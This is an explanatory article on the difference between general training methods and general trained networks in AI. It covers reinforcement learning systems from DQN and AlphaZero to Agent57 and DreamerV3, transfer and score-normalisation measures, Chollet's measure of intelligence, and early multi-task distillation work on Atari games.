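# General training methods and general models: two meanings of generality in AI

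## What can be general: the method, the network or the ability to learn

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system general for two reasons. Its training method may work on many tasks, though users must train a new neural network for each, or a single trained network may do many tasks. DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari video games, and AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go, are general as methods. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is general as a network, and so are the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these two models playing unfamiliar games and building new ones. The ability to learn new tasks can also be general, which complicates the distinction because this ability can belong to either the method or the network.

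### Tasks, networks and recipes

A task is anything that presents situations to respond to and has a way to score the responses. The definition is stricter in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the reward for each step, and where an episode starts and ends. Chess and the Atari game Breakout both fit this definition. What counts as a single task is still partly a matter of choice. "Atari" could be one task, or each game could be, or each level of each game, and any claim that a system does "hundreds of tasks" depends on that choice.

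A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a screen image or a sentence, into an output, such as a move or a word. The network's design fixes the arithmetic, but the weights determine what the network does, so two networks of identical design can play different games, one Pong and the other Breakout, because their weights differ. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on data, measures the error or the reward, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and this is what an evaluator tests. The recipe is everything the developers fix before training on a task begins: the learning algorithm, the network design, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment) and the procedure.

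Write R for a recipe and D1, D2, …, Dn for the data from n tasks. In reinforcement learning the "data" includes whatever experience the program gathers by playing. Developers who train on each task separately get n sets of weights:

R(D1), R(D2), …, R(Dn)

The evaluator scores each set on its own task only. If all n scores are good, R has recipe generality. Developers who pool the data and train once get a single set of weights:

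R(D1 ∪ D2 ∪ … ∪ Dn)

The evaluator scores this one set on all n tasks. If all the scores are good, the network has single-model generality. The separately trained networks are specialists, and the pooled network is a generalist.

Neither property implies the other. A recipe can succeed when each task is trained separately but fail when all the tasks are trained together, because training on one task can damage performance on another (interference). It can also succeed on the tasks together but fail on one of them alone, if that task has little data and training on the others helps.

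A generalist also has to identify which task it is facing. Often the input makes this clear, since a Pong screen looks different from a Breakout screen. When it doesn't, the designer can supply the goal as an extra input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) formalizes this with a policy, the rule that picks actions, that takes both a goal g and the current situation as input. Training looks for a single policy with high expected reward across many goals and environments. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, relied on context instead when they trained Gato, a single network, on 604 tasks. The same weights caption images, play Atari and move a robot arm, and the context determines whether the output is text, a button press or a joint torque.

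An easy way to satisfy the definition of single-model generality is to put n specialist models in one file and add a switch that sends each input to the right one. The combined model does well on all n tasks even though its parts have learned nothing from each other. Good scores on the training tasks therefore can't show that the tasks share anything inside the network. An evaluator needs evidence about new tasks to show that.

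The choice between separate and pooled training also arises for workflows, not just weights. *ST-Bench* (2026) tests methods that automatically design workflows for teams of AI agents doing scientific research tasks. It compares fitting a workflow to each task with fitting one to a category of related tasks. For two of the design methods, GPTSwarm and MetaAgent, the shared workflow did about as well or better. Two others, AFlow and AutoAgents, did much better with a separate workflow for each task. The effect of sharing therefore depends on the design method as well as on how similar the tasks are.

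### What carries over to the next task

Much work falls between these two extremes. The easiest way to place a system is to ask what its developers reuse for a new task.

1. The algorithm. They keep the learning procedure, retune the settings by hand and train new weights.
2. The algorithm and the settings. They retune nothing and train new weights. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, used one configuration on more than 150 tasks in this way, as Luo and colleagues note, with separate models and policies for those tasks.
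3. Pretrained weights, followed by fine-tuning. They start from an existing network and train it further on the new task, which leaves them with a separate copy for that task.
4. Unchanged weights, on tasks that were part of training.
5. Unchanged weights, on a held-out task that played no part in training.

A person who retunes an algorithm's settings for every game is doing some of the adapting, but the final score is credited entirely to the algorithm. Fine-tuning is ambiguous in another way, because each fine-tuned copy of a general model may be a specialist.

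Luo and colleagues sort game-playing agents into four settings that partly match this scale. Per-game training, as in DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3, reuses the algorithm and its settings. Parameter sharing, as in Gato, reuses a policy's weights, and what remains is held-out testing or fine-tuning. Formal specification fits the scale badly. In competitions such as General Game Playing, a solver receives the rules of a new game in a formal language and reasons from them. The solver and the format of the rules are reused across games, and the solver need not have trained weights.

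The remaining setting, test-time adaptation, keeps a base model and gives it something new to work from. The agent REGENT retrieves recorded demonstrations from a game outside its training and acts on them with no further training. Another agent, Twin, writes a program that simulates the unknown game, checks it against what has happened so far and searches for good moves inside the simulation. Both agents face an unfamiliar game, but they receive different help. The survey therefore treats use with no examples, retrieval of demonstrations and fine-tuning as tests of different forms of transfer. A report that a model "plays unseen games" is hard to interpret unless it states which of these was used.

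Evaluations on "unseen" tasks also need to specify what is new. Luo and colleagues distinguish a new map, a new mode and a new game. A new map usually keeps the same controls and rules, so success on it shows robustness under those controls and rules. A new mode of the same game can change the objective or the opponents, and in earlier Atari experiments policies sometimes failed after changes that look small to a person. A new game can change everything, but games with different titles may share most of their controls and goals, so the order map, mode, game is not a ranking of difficulty.

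When models are trained on much of the internet, it is also unclear whether a task was held out from training. SpireBench, a benchmark in the survey, replaced every term in the card game Slay the Spire with a new name, and the results showed that the models' performance depended partly on prior knowledge of the game.

### Scores on one scale

Comparing results across tasks requires a common scale, and raw game scores don't provide one. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test bed for general agents, tried dividing each score by that of a player who presses buttons at random. In Freeway the random player scores close to 0, so learning programs that scored between 10 and 20 had ratios in the thousands. In Asteroids no learning program had a ratio above 1. Adding a constant to every score would also have changed the ratios.

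Using two reference points removes both problems. The formula in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DQN, is:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0%, the human reference player gets 100%, and an agent worse than random gets a negative number. Adding a constant to all the raw scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the result. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for Breakout as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a professional tester. An agent that scores 16.1 therefore gets 100 × (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 50%.

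However, the maximum score on this scale differs between games. An agent that scores 400 in Breakout gets about 1,383%, while perfect play in Pong gets only 118%, because the references there are −20.7 and 14.6 and the best possible result is 21. The average of the two percentages is about 750%, nearly all of it from Breakout. That is a good reason to prefer the median or the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses. The formula also doesn't account for the number of networks, so a high average over 50 games could come from 50 specialists or from one generalist.

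Transfer needs a comparison between two training runs on the new task, one from pretrained weights and one from scratch:

transfer gain = score after pretraining − score from scratch, with equal data from the new task

A negative result means that the earlier training did harm, which researchers call negative transfer.

This is a single measurement from a pair of learning curves, and the gap between them can widen, shrink or reverse as data accumulates. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list other measures. Jumpstart is the advantage before any training on the new task, so it doesn't measure learning on that task. Asymptotic performance compares the two learners once both have stopped improving, which may take too long to observe. Time to threshold compares how long each takes to reach a chosen score, and the result depends on which score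 is chosen. Total reward and the transfer ratio use the area under the curves, but adding a point to every episode's reward changes the ratio. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, but they consider none of them suitable for comparing transfer across domains.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measure the benefit of pretraining in data instead of points, by how much more data a network of the same size would need to match the pretrained one if it were trained from scratch. If a pretrained network does as well with 100 examples as a fresh one does with 400, pretraining has in effect multiplied the dataset by four. They call the extra 300 examples the effective data transferred. For language models with little fine-tuning data, they found that this quantity follows a power law in the number of weights and the size of the fine-tuning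 dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose one training recipe, with the same settings each time, produces three specialist models and one generalist. Task D is new to all four models. The scores below are on the same scale.

| Network | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D, after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 90 | near 0 | near 0 | not measured |
| Specialist for B | near 0 | 85 | near 0 | not measured |
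| Specialist for C | near 0 | near 0 | 80 | not measured |
| Generalist | 75 | 70 | 72 | 60 |
| New network, from scratch | – | – | – | 40 |

The scores of 90, 85 and 80 are evidence that the recipe R is general, at least over these three tasks. The near-zero scores show that no network in the first three rows is general. Reporting an average of 85 for "the system" would hide this, because no single checkpoint averages more than about 30 over the three tasks.

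The generalist's scores of 75, 70 and 72 support single-model generality, though they are 15, 15 and 8 points below the specialists' scores. These gaps are evidence of interference between tasks only if the generalist had as much data from each task as the specialist did, and a network and training budget large enough for all three. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) meets the first condition by matching the number of samples from the target game. Its generalists did about as well as specialists or better, and the extra samples from other games did not degrade performance on the target game. The gaps in the table might also close under a fairer comparison.

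The scores of 60 and 40 give a transfer gain of 20 points at 100 examples, which supports the claim that earlier training helped the network learn task D. They are not evidence that the generalist can do D with unchanged weights, since it trained on D and the table has no score for it at zero examples. They also don't show that breadth helped, because the control scores that belong in the empty cells of the last column are missing. The specialist for A might have reached 58 with the same 100 examples, and then nearly all of the gain would come from having had any earlier training, with very little due to training on three tasks instead of one.

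Narvekar and colleagues use "weak transfer" for evaluations that ignore earlier training and "strong transfer" for evaluations that count it. The 20-point gain is a weak-transfer figure. If tasks A, B and C took 1,000 examples each, a strong-transfer evaluation would compare the generalist, trained on 3,100 examples in total, with a fresh network trained on 3,100 examples of D, and the fresh network might well do better. Taylor and Stone think either kind of evaluation can be right, depending on the goal. Someone who already has the generalist has little reason to count its earlier training, while someone building it only to solve D should count all the training.

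### Chollet's producer and product

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) formalizes a distinction similar to the one between a recipe and its weights. Chollet starts from two old ideas of intelligence, skill at particular tasks and the ability to acquire new skills, and argues that AI researchers kept measuring skill when they wanted to know about the ability to acquire it. In his formalism, that ability belongs to an "intelligent system", which produces "skill programs" that perform the tasks. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is an algorithm that generates and trains networks for games, and the skill program is the network it outputs after training on one game. In the notation above, R corresponds to the intelligent system and R(D1) to a skill program.

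The two interact in a training phase and an evaluation phase. At each step of training:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The intelligent system produces a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
5. The intelligent system updates its own state from the feedback.

When training ends, the system outputs one last skill program. Evaluation then runs that program, fixed apart from its working memory, on new situations, and the intelligent system takes no part. Skill is the program's average result over all possible evaluations, so by construction it belongs to the product. Intelligence belongs to the producer, and Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which the producer turns what it knows and experiences into skill. Leaving out the weights for the value of each task, each task contributes roughly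 the expected value of:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The measure of intelligence is the average over a chosen scope of tasks. Priors are the part of a good solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty increases with how much a good solution for the evaluation differs from the simplest program that would have been perfect in training, and is zero if that program also suffices for the evaluation. Chollet expresses all three through algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Nobody can compute this length in general, so in practice evaluators can use the formula to decide what to control for, but not to calculate a score.

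Two recipes might each produce a Breakout network that scores 90, one after a thousand games and the other after a million. The networks are equally skilled, but the faster recipe is more intelligent in Chollet's sense if both started with equal priors and the extra games carried information that the slower one needed. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a dense sample of a video game's situations with the right action for each. Given unlimited data, it can "solve" any such game with hardly any power to generalise. A recipe can therefore be general, in the sense of producing good scores on many tasks, and still have very little intelligence in Chollet's sense if each score took enormous amounts of play.

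His distinction between two kinds of generalisation also applies to recipes. A system shows system-centric generalisation when it handles situations that are new to it. Developer-aware generalisation requires the situations to be new to the system's developers as well. Developers who adjusted a recipe while watching its scores on 50 games have put some knowledge of those games into R, even though each network starts from random weights. A fairer test of R would fix every setting before the games are chosen.

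The formalism fits generalists less neatly. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the intelligent system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, which describes DQN well but a pretrained network badly. He notes that the definitions extend to systems that keep learning across tasks. In the worked example, the generalist's training on A, B and C then counts either as priors for task D or as earlier experience. Both appear in the denominator, so to the extent that the training is relevant to D, the formula counts it against the system, much as strong transfer does. The rise from 40 to 60 is a gain in skill but might not be a gain in intelligence.

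A language model that learns from examples in its input is even harder to classify under Chollet's definitions. Its weights stay fixed, so it looks like a skill program with a working memory, produced by a training run. But it can also take a few examples of an unfamiliar task and produce suitable behaviour, which is the role of an intelligent system. The definitions seem to permit both readings because they assign the two roles by what an object does in a given test. Anyone applying them to such a model must first decide whether each prompt is another situation within one enormous task or a short training phase for a small task of its own.

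## 2013 to 2020: one algorithm, a new network for every game

The famous game-playing programs of the 2010s used general training methods, but each trained network played only one game. DeepMind built most of them and tested several on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that connects a learning program to an emulated Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each step the program receives a 160 by 210 pixel screen in 128 colours and any change in the score, and sends back one of 18 joystick actions.

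*The Arcade Learning Environment* states a goal of competence across many games without tailoring to any of them. To avoid settings that suited only the tuning games, the researchers tuned each method on five games and then ran it with the same settings on 50 others. Each method still trained separately on each of the 50, so although the settings were chosen without those games, every agent was tested on a game it had trained on.

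The split was immediately useful because it showed that DISCO, a method that tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. Learning methods of the time beat simple baselines, such as random play or repeating a single action, in 40 of 55 games, but no method did well on all of them.

### DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) learns by estimating action values. The value of an action is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with each reward shrunk by 1% for every step of delay. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), trained the network in a loop:

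1. The program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the latest four, which lets the network detect movement.
2. The network outputs one value for each available action. It has three convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, and two ordinary ones.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest value and otherwise picks at random. The share of random choices falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
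4. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay memory, which holds the latest million frames.
5. It draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the weights to move the network's estimates towards these targets:

target = reward + 0.99 × (highest action value in the next situation)

If an action earned 1 point and the best value in the next situation is 10, the target is 10.9. An estimate of 9 for that action then rises slightly.

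Earlier attempts to combine this kind of learning with neural networks were often unstable, for two reasons that DQN addresses. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, so training on them in order biases the network towards whatever is happening at the moment. DQN prevents this by training on random draws from the replay memory. The targets also depend on the network's own estimates, so raising an estimate can raise its target too, and the values can keep growing. DQN therefore computes the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates only at intervals.

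Mnih and colleagues ran DQN on 49 games and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On 29 games, DQN scored more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, the paper's threshold for human level. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, while the network for each game trained on about 38 days of play. DQN did worst relative to the tester on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct actions before the first reward.

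They trained a separate network on each game, with the same design, algorithm and settings. They chose the settings through an informal search on five of the 49 games. That could have inflated the result, but it seems to have made little difference. The networks passed the 75% threshold on four of those five games and on 25 of the other 44, so excluding the five lowers the share from 59% to 57%.

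### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a more general version of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), which ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

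Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. It runs 800 simulations, and each one follows moves that have a high probability, a high average forecast and few earlier visits. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it draws on the search. The program plays both sides of the game this way until it has a result, z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

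loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result, the second makes p more like π, and the third discourages large weights. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the network. Each network started from random weights and was trained for 700,000 steps.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games and lost 8. It also beat an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

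Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. They changed only one search setting between games, the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. They set the noise parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, using smaller values for games with more legal moves. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero doesn't use this fact, because it isn't true of chess or shogi.

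The networks also had different inputs and outputs. The input was a stack of board-sized grids called planes, each recording one kind of fact about the position, such as where a player's knights stood. Go used 17 planes, chess 119 and shogi 362. The output covered 362 possible moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. The chess network therefore could not take a Go position as input.

### MuZero

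AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect copy of the rules to work out what position each move leads to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced this with a model that the program learns from play. MuZero has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers.
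- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the expected reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero's search runs entirely on hidden states. In training, the program predicts five steps ahead using the actions it actually took, then compares its predictions with the rewards, results and search probabilities that followed. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help predict these quantities. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the current position, but not for the predicted positions in its search.

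MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, it also had higher mean and median scores than R2D2, the best earlier agent, and beat it in 42 of them.

Some settings differed between games, however. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, and it discounted future rewards only in Atari. Its input was the last eight positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess (so that it could predict draws), and the last 32 colour frames with their actions in Atari. Elsewhere, the developers avoided game-specific settings. The search needed values on a scale from 0 to 1, but Atari scores have no common maximum. Entering each game's maximum by hand would have added knowledge of the game, so MuZero rescaled values using the smallest and largest found so far in the search.

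### Agent57 and DreamerV3

MuZero had high average scores but failed completely at some games. It scored 27,469% of the human reference in Beam Rider but about the same as random play in Venture, and it beat the reference on only 51 of the 57 games. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) focused on the worst games instead of the average, and their agent beat the reference on all 57.

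Different games need different settings. In Skiing, the player receives a penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01% of its size, so an early mistake has almost no effect on learning. At 0.9999, the reward counts for about 90%. R2D2 beat the human reference in Skiing with a discount of 0.9999, but using that discount for every game made its training unstable and lowered its scores in other games.

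Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies, each with its own discount and its own bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller picks one policy at the start of each episode and gradually favours those that score well. In the game Skiing it soon settled on a high discount, and in Hero it usually chose a large bonus and a low discount. The algorithm therefore does some of the tuning for each game that people would otherwise do by hand.

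Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. These results slightly overstate its performance because they use the highest average score it reached in each game during training. A later agent, MEME, learned faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists MEME's average score in Alien as 41,049 points after 200 million frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 after a billion, although Agent57 reached 252,890 after 90 billion.

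Agent57 was a weaker test of a general training method than the one the ALE's designers had proposed. Its developers knew all 57 games and where earlier agents had failed, and they measured their improvements on ten hard games from the same set, so it did not demonstrate what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation.

DreamerV3 was tested on a broader range of tasks, about 150 in all, including robot control, Atari, three-dimensional navigation and Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) reports that a single configuration beat specialised methods across them. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model to generate imagined experience on which to train a policy. Rewards and inputs vary enormously in scale between the tasks, so DreamerV3 normalises and transforms them to keep the same settings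 working. It also collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, a task that takes many steps and offers few rewards, though *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it succeeds only occasionally.

### What each game still needed from people

| System | Same for every game | Different between games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Algorithm, settings, network design up to the last layer | Weights, number of actions (4 to 18) |
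| AlphaZero | Algorithm, main network design, nearly all settings | Weights, rules, input planes, move encoding, exploration noise, limit on game length |
| MuZero | Algorithm, the three learned functions | Weights, inputs, legal moves in the current position; search length and discount (board games or Atari) |
| Agent57 | Algorithm, settings, the family of 32 policies | Weights, and the policies that the controller comes to favour |
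| DreamerV3 | Algorithm, settings | Weights of the learned model and the policy |

The last column contains very little expert knowledge, which was the main achievement of these programs. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, evaluated positions using human-designed features such as king safety and pawn structure. It also had a book of openings, a table of perfect endgame play and many search rules specific to chess. Most of this would have had to be replaced for Stockfish to play shogi, whereas adapting AlphaZero involved writing down the rules, encoding the board and moves, and changing a noise setting. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

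Mnih and colleagues list even less prior knowledge for DQN: the input is an image, the game has a score, and the player has a known number of actions and, in some games, lives. They didn't tell the network what any action does. They made one change to the games during training, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings could work for games with very different scores. The network therefore couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones, which could hurt performance in games where the difference matters.

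Computing replaced much of the expert work. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train each network, and it played 44 million games of chess against itself. The next game required a similar amount of computing, because none of the chess weights carried over.

### One name for many networks

The papers describe all this accurately, but their wording is easy to misread. Mnih and colleagues call DQN the first artificial agent "capable of learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks". This describes what DQN could learn, since no single trained DQN excelled at a diverse array of tasks. The abstract mentions the same algorithm, network architecture and settings, while the statement that each game had a different network comes in the methods section at the end. Google Research told the public that DQN worked "out of the box" across the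 games, which is true of the training method but could suggest a player that was already trained.

The word "architecture" causes similar confusion. *Learning to Play* calls it surprising that AlphaZero can play three games with one architecture. That is correct if the word means the design of the network, but a reader who takes it to mean the network itself will think that one trained network plays all three games. The names add to the confusion, because "AlphaZero" refers to three sets of weights and "Agent57" to at least 57.

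MIT Technology Review tried to correct the misreading in an article on Agent57. It explained that Agent57 must retrain for each new game, remarked that "this often gets missed", and made the same point about AlphaZero. But it went slightly too far when it said that Agent57 cannot learn 57 games at once. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 on one game at a time, so their results don't show whether it could learn the games together. Other researchers were already trying to train one network on many Atari games.

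### Tests on changed games and new levels

A network trained only on Breakout might still have learned something general about paddles and balls, so separate training alone doesn't prove that a network is narrow. To test how general the learning was, researchers changed the games slightly.

Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes, which the manufacturers had added for human players. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, raised concerns about how differently researchers were using the ALE, and the same project made these modes available in it. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, then trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested the unchanged networks on nine other variants. For comparison, they trained new networks on each variant for equally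 long. Five of the results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Variant | Network from the default mode | Network trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |

Freeway is the clearest case. The player guides a chicken up the screen through traffic, so going up and avoiding the cars is a reasonable strategy in every mode. The network scored 31.4 in the default mode but 0.2 in heavier traffic, where repeating one action for the whole game scored 5.0. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway network at intervals during its training on the default mode. Its score in the modes with heavier traffic rose and then fell, which suggests that it was fitting details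 of the default mode. The Hero result is weaker evidence against the network, because a network that has never got past level 4 has had no practice on level 5.

The weights were sometimes useful as a starting point. When Farebrother and colleagues trained the default-mode networks for another 50 million frames on the new variant, the Freeway score in heavier traffic rose to 22.5, against 4.8 from scratch. They warn that much of this gain may come from a tendency to move up, which makes it easier to find the first reward. In Hero, starting from the old weights led to a lower score, 497 against 1,425 from scratch. But when they had trained the original network with regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from relying on a few units or very large weights), the fine-tuned network scored 4,105.

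Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested for memorisation more directly in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games whose levels a program generates at random, so researchers can train on some levels and test on others. The team trained separate agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

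In another experiment, agents always began on the same level and progressed through the rest in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. Most became competent on the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general. This casts doubt on what high Atari scores measure, since an Atari agent also meets nearly the same situations repeatedly and can score as well by memorising a route as by learning a skill. The result is evidence about training on too little variety more than about any particular algorithm, because the same algorithm generalised to new levels when it was trained on enough different ones.

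Some of the recipes also worked poorly on Procgen. The small network design from the DQN work almost completely failed to train on it. Rainbow, a successor of DQN, learned almost nothing with its default settings and made progress only after Cobbe and colleagues changed how it trained. PPO, with the settings they had tuned for Procgen, got competitive scores on Atari after training again on each game.

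## 2015 to 2021: first attempts to train one network on many tasks

Within a year of the DQN paper, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Toronto tried to train one network to play several Atari games, but training DQN on all the games at once worked badly. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained one DQN on eight games. The network often became reasonably good at a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress in others, such as Breakout and Pong. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained a single DQN on three games and reached 83.5% of the performance of DQNs trained on each game separately. In early trials with ten games, a single DQN did no better than chance on most of them.

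The trouble was probably in the training, not the size of the networks. Rusu and colleagues also found that a network with a fifteenth of DQN's weights could play a game about as well as DQN if it learned by copying a trained DQN.

### Forgetting, conflict and scale

If a network is trained on task A and then only on task B, the loss for B does not penalize changes to the weights that A needs. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) describes how the network then abruptly loses its ability to do A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the tasks throughout training prevents this, but developers must then either have all the tasks available at once or store old data and replay it, and the amount to store grows with the number of tasks.

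Even when the tasks are mixed, they can pull the weights in different directions. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradients for the two tasks are:

g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1)

Task A has gradient (4, 0), so it needs a smaller first weight, while task B has gradient (−1, 1) and needs a larger one. Adding the gradients gives (3, 1), and a step of size 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.01). This changes the loss on A by about 4 × (−0.03) = −0.12 and the loss on B by about (−1) × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.01) = +0.02, so A improves but B gets worse.

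*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) counts two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, as it is here. Its remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g_B′ = g_B − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_A‖²) g_A = (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is now (2, 3). The same step size lowers the loss on A by 0.08 and the loss on B by 0.01. The method is less well justified for more than two tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its proof of convergence covers only two tasks. In practice, PCGrad also relies on projecting the gradients in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

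Large rewards make conflicts worse. If task A gave ten times as many points and its gradient grew to (40, 0), the original step would raise the loss on B by 0.38 instead of 0.02, even though A was no more important. Atari games differ in reward scale by far more than a factor of ten. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the average return (the discounted sum of future rewards) passed 2,500 during training in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. DQN counts every reward as +1 or −1, which only partly solves this because some games give rewards much more often than others.

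### Copying specialists into one network

The Toronto and DeepMind groups found nearly the same way around these problems, and *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that their papers went online on the same day. They trained a specialist for each game first, then trained one new network to imitate all of them. This is distillation, with the specialists as teachers and the new network as the student:

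1. Train a DQN on each game and freeze its weights.
2. Collect situations from a game, and record the value that the game's teacher gives to each action. In *Policy Distillation* the teacher plays the game. In *Actor-Mimic* the student plays, so it gets the teacher's advice on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.
3. Turn the teacher's values Q into probabilities, where τ is a setting called the temperature: probability of action a = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), summing over all actions b.
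4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and keep switching between games.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so a high-scoring game no longer dominates training. The targets also stay fixed, whereas DQN's targets change with its own estimates. A single action rarely changes the outcome much, so the actions' values are close together and the temperature matters. If two actions are worth 10.00 and 10.02, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%, and a student learns almost nothing from the difference. Rusu and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.01, which gives 12% and 88%.

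Parisotto and colleagues trained one student network, with the same design as a single teacher, to play eight games. They describe it as close to expert level on seven of them, which is generous, since it averaged 59% of the teacher's score in Crazy Climber and 68% in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the game they concede, it averaged 28%. It averaged 288% in Atlantis, but mostly because the teacher was erratic there and averaged about a tenth of its own best score.

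On three games, the student that Rusu and colleagues trained reached 116.9% of its teachers' performance, against 83.5% for the DQN that had learned the same games jointly. The improvement over the teachers came from copying, not from the games helping each other, and sharing the network lowered scores only slightly. Students that copied only one game did just as well: in Q\*bert, the single-game student reached 155% of its teacher's score and the three-game student 150%. With ten games and a network four times as large, the average fell to 89.3%, and scores for individual games ranged from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. This student had a separate output layer for each game, and the researchers specified which game it was playing.

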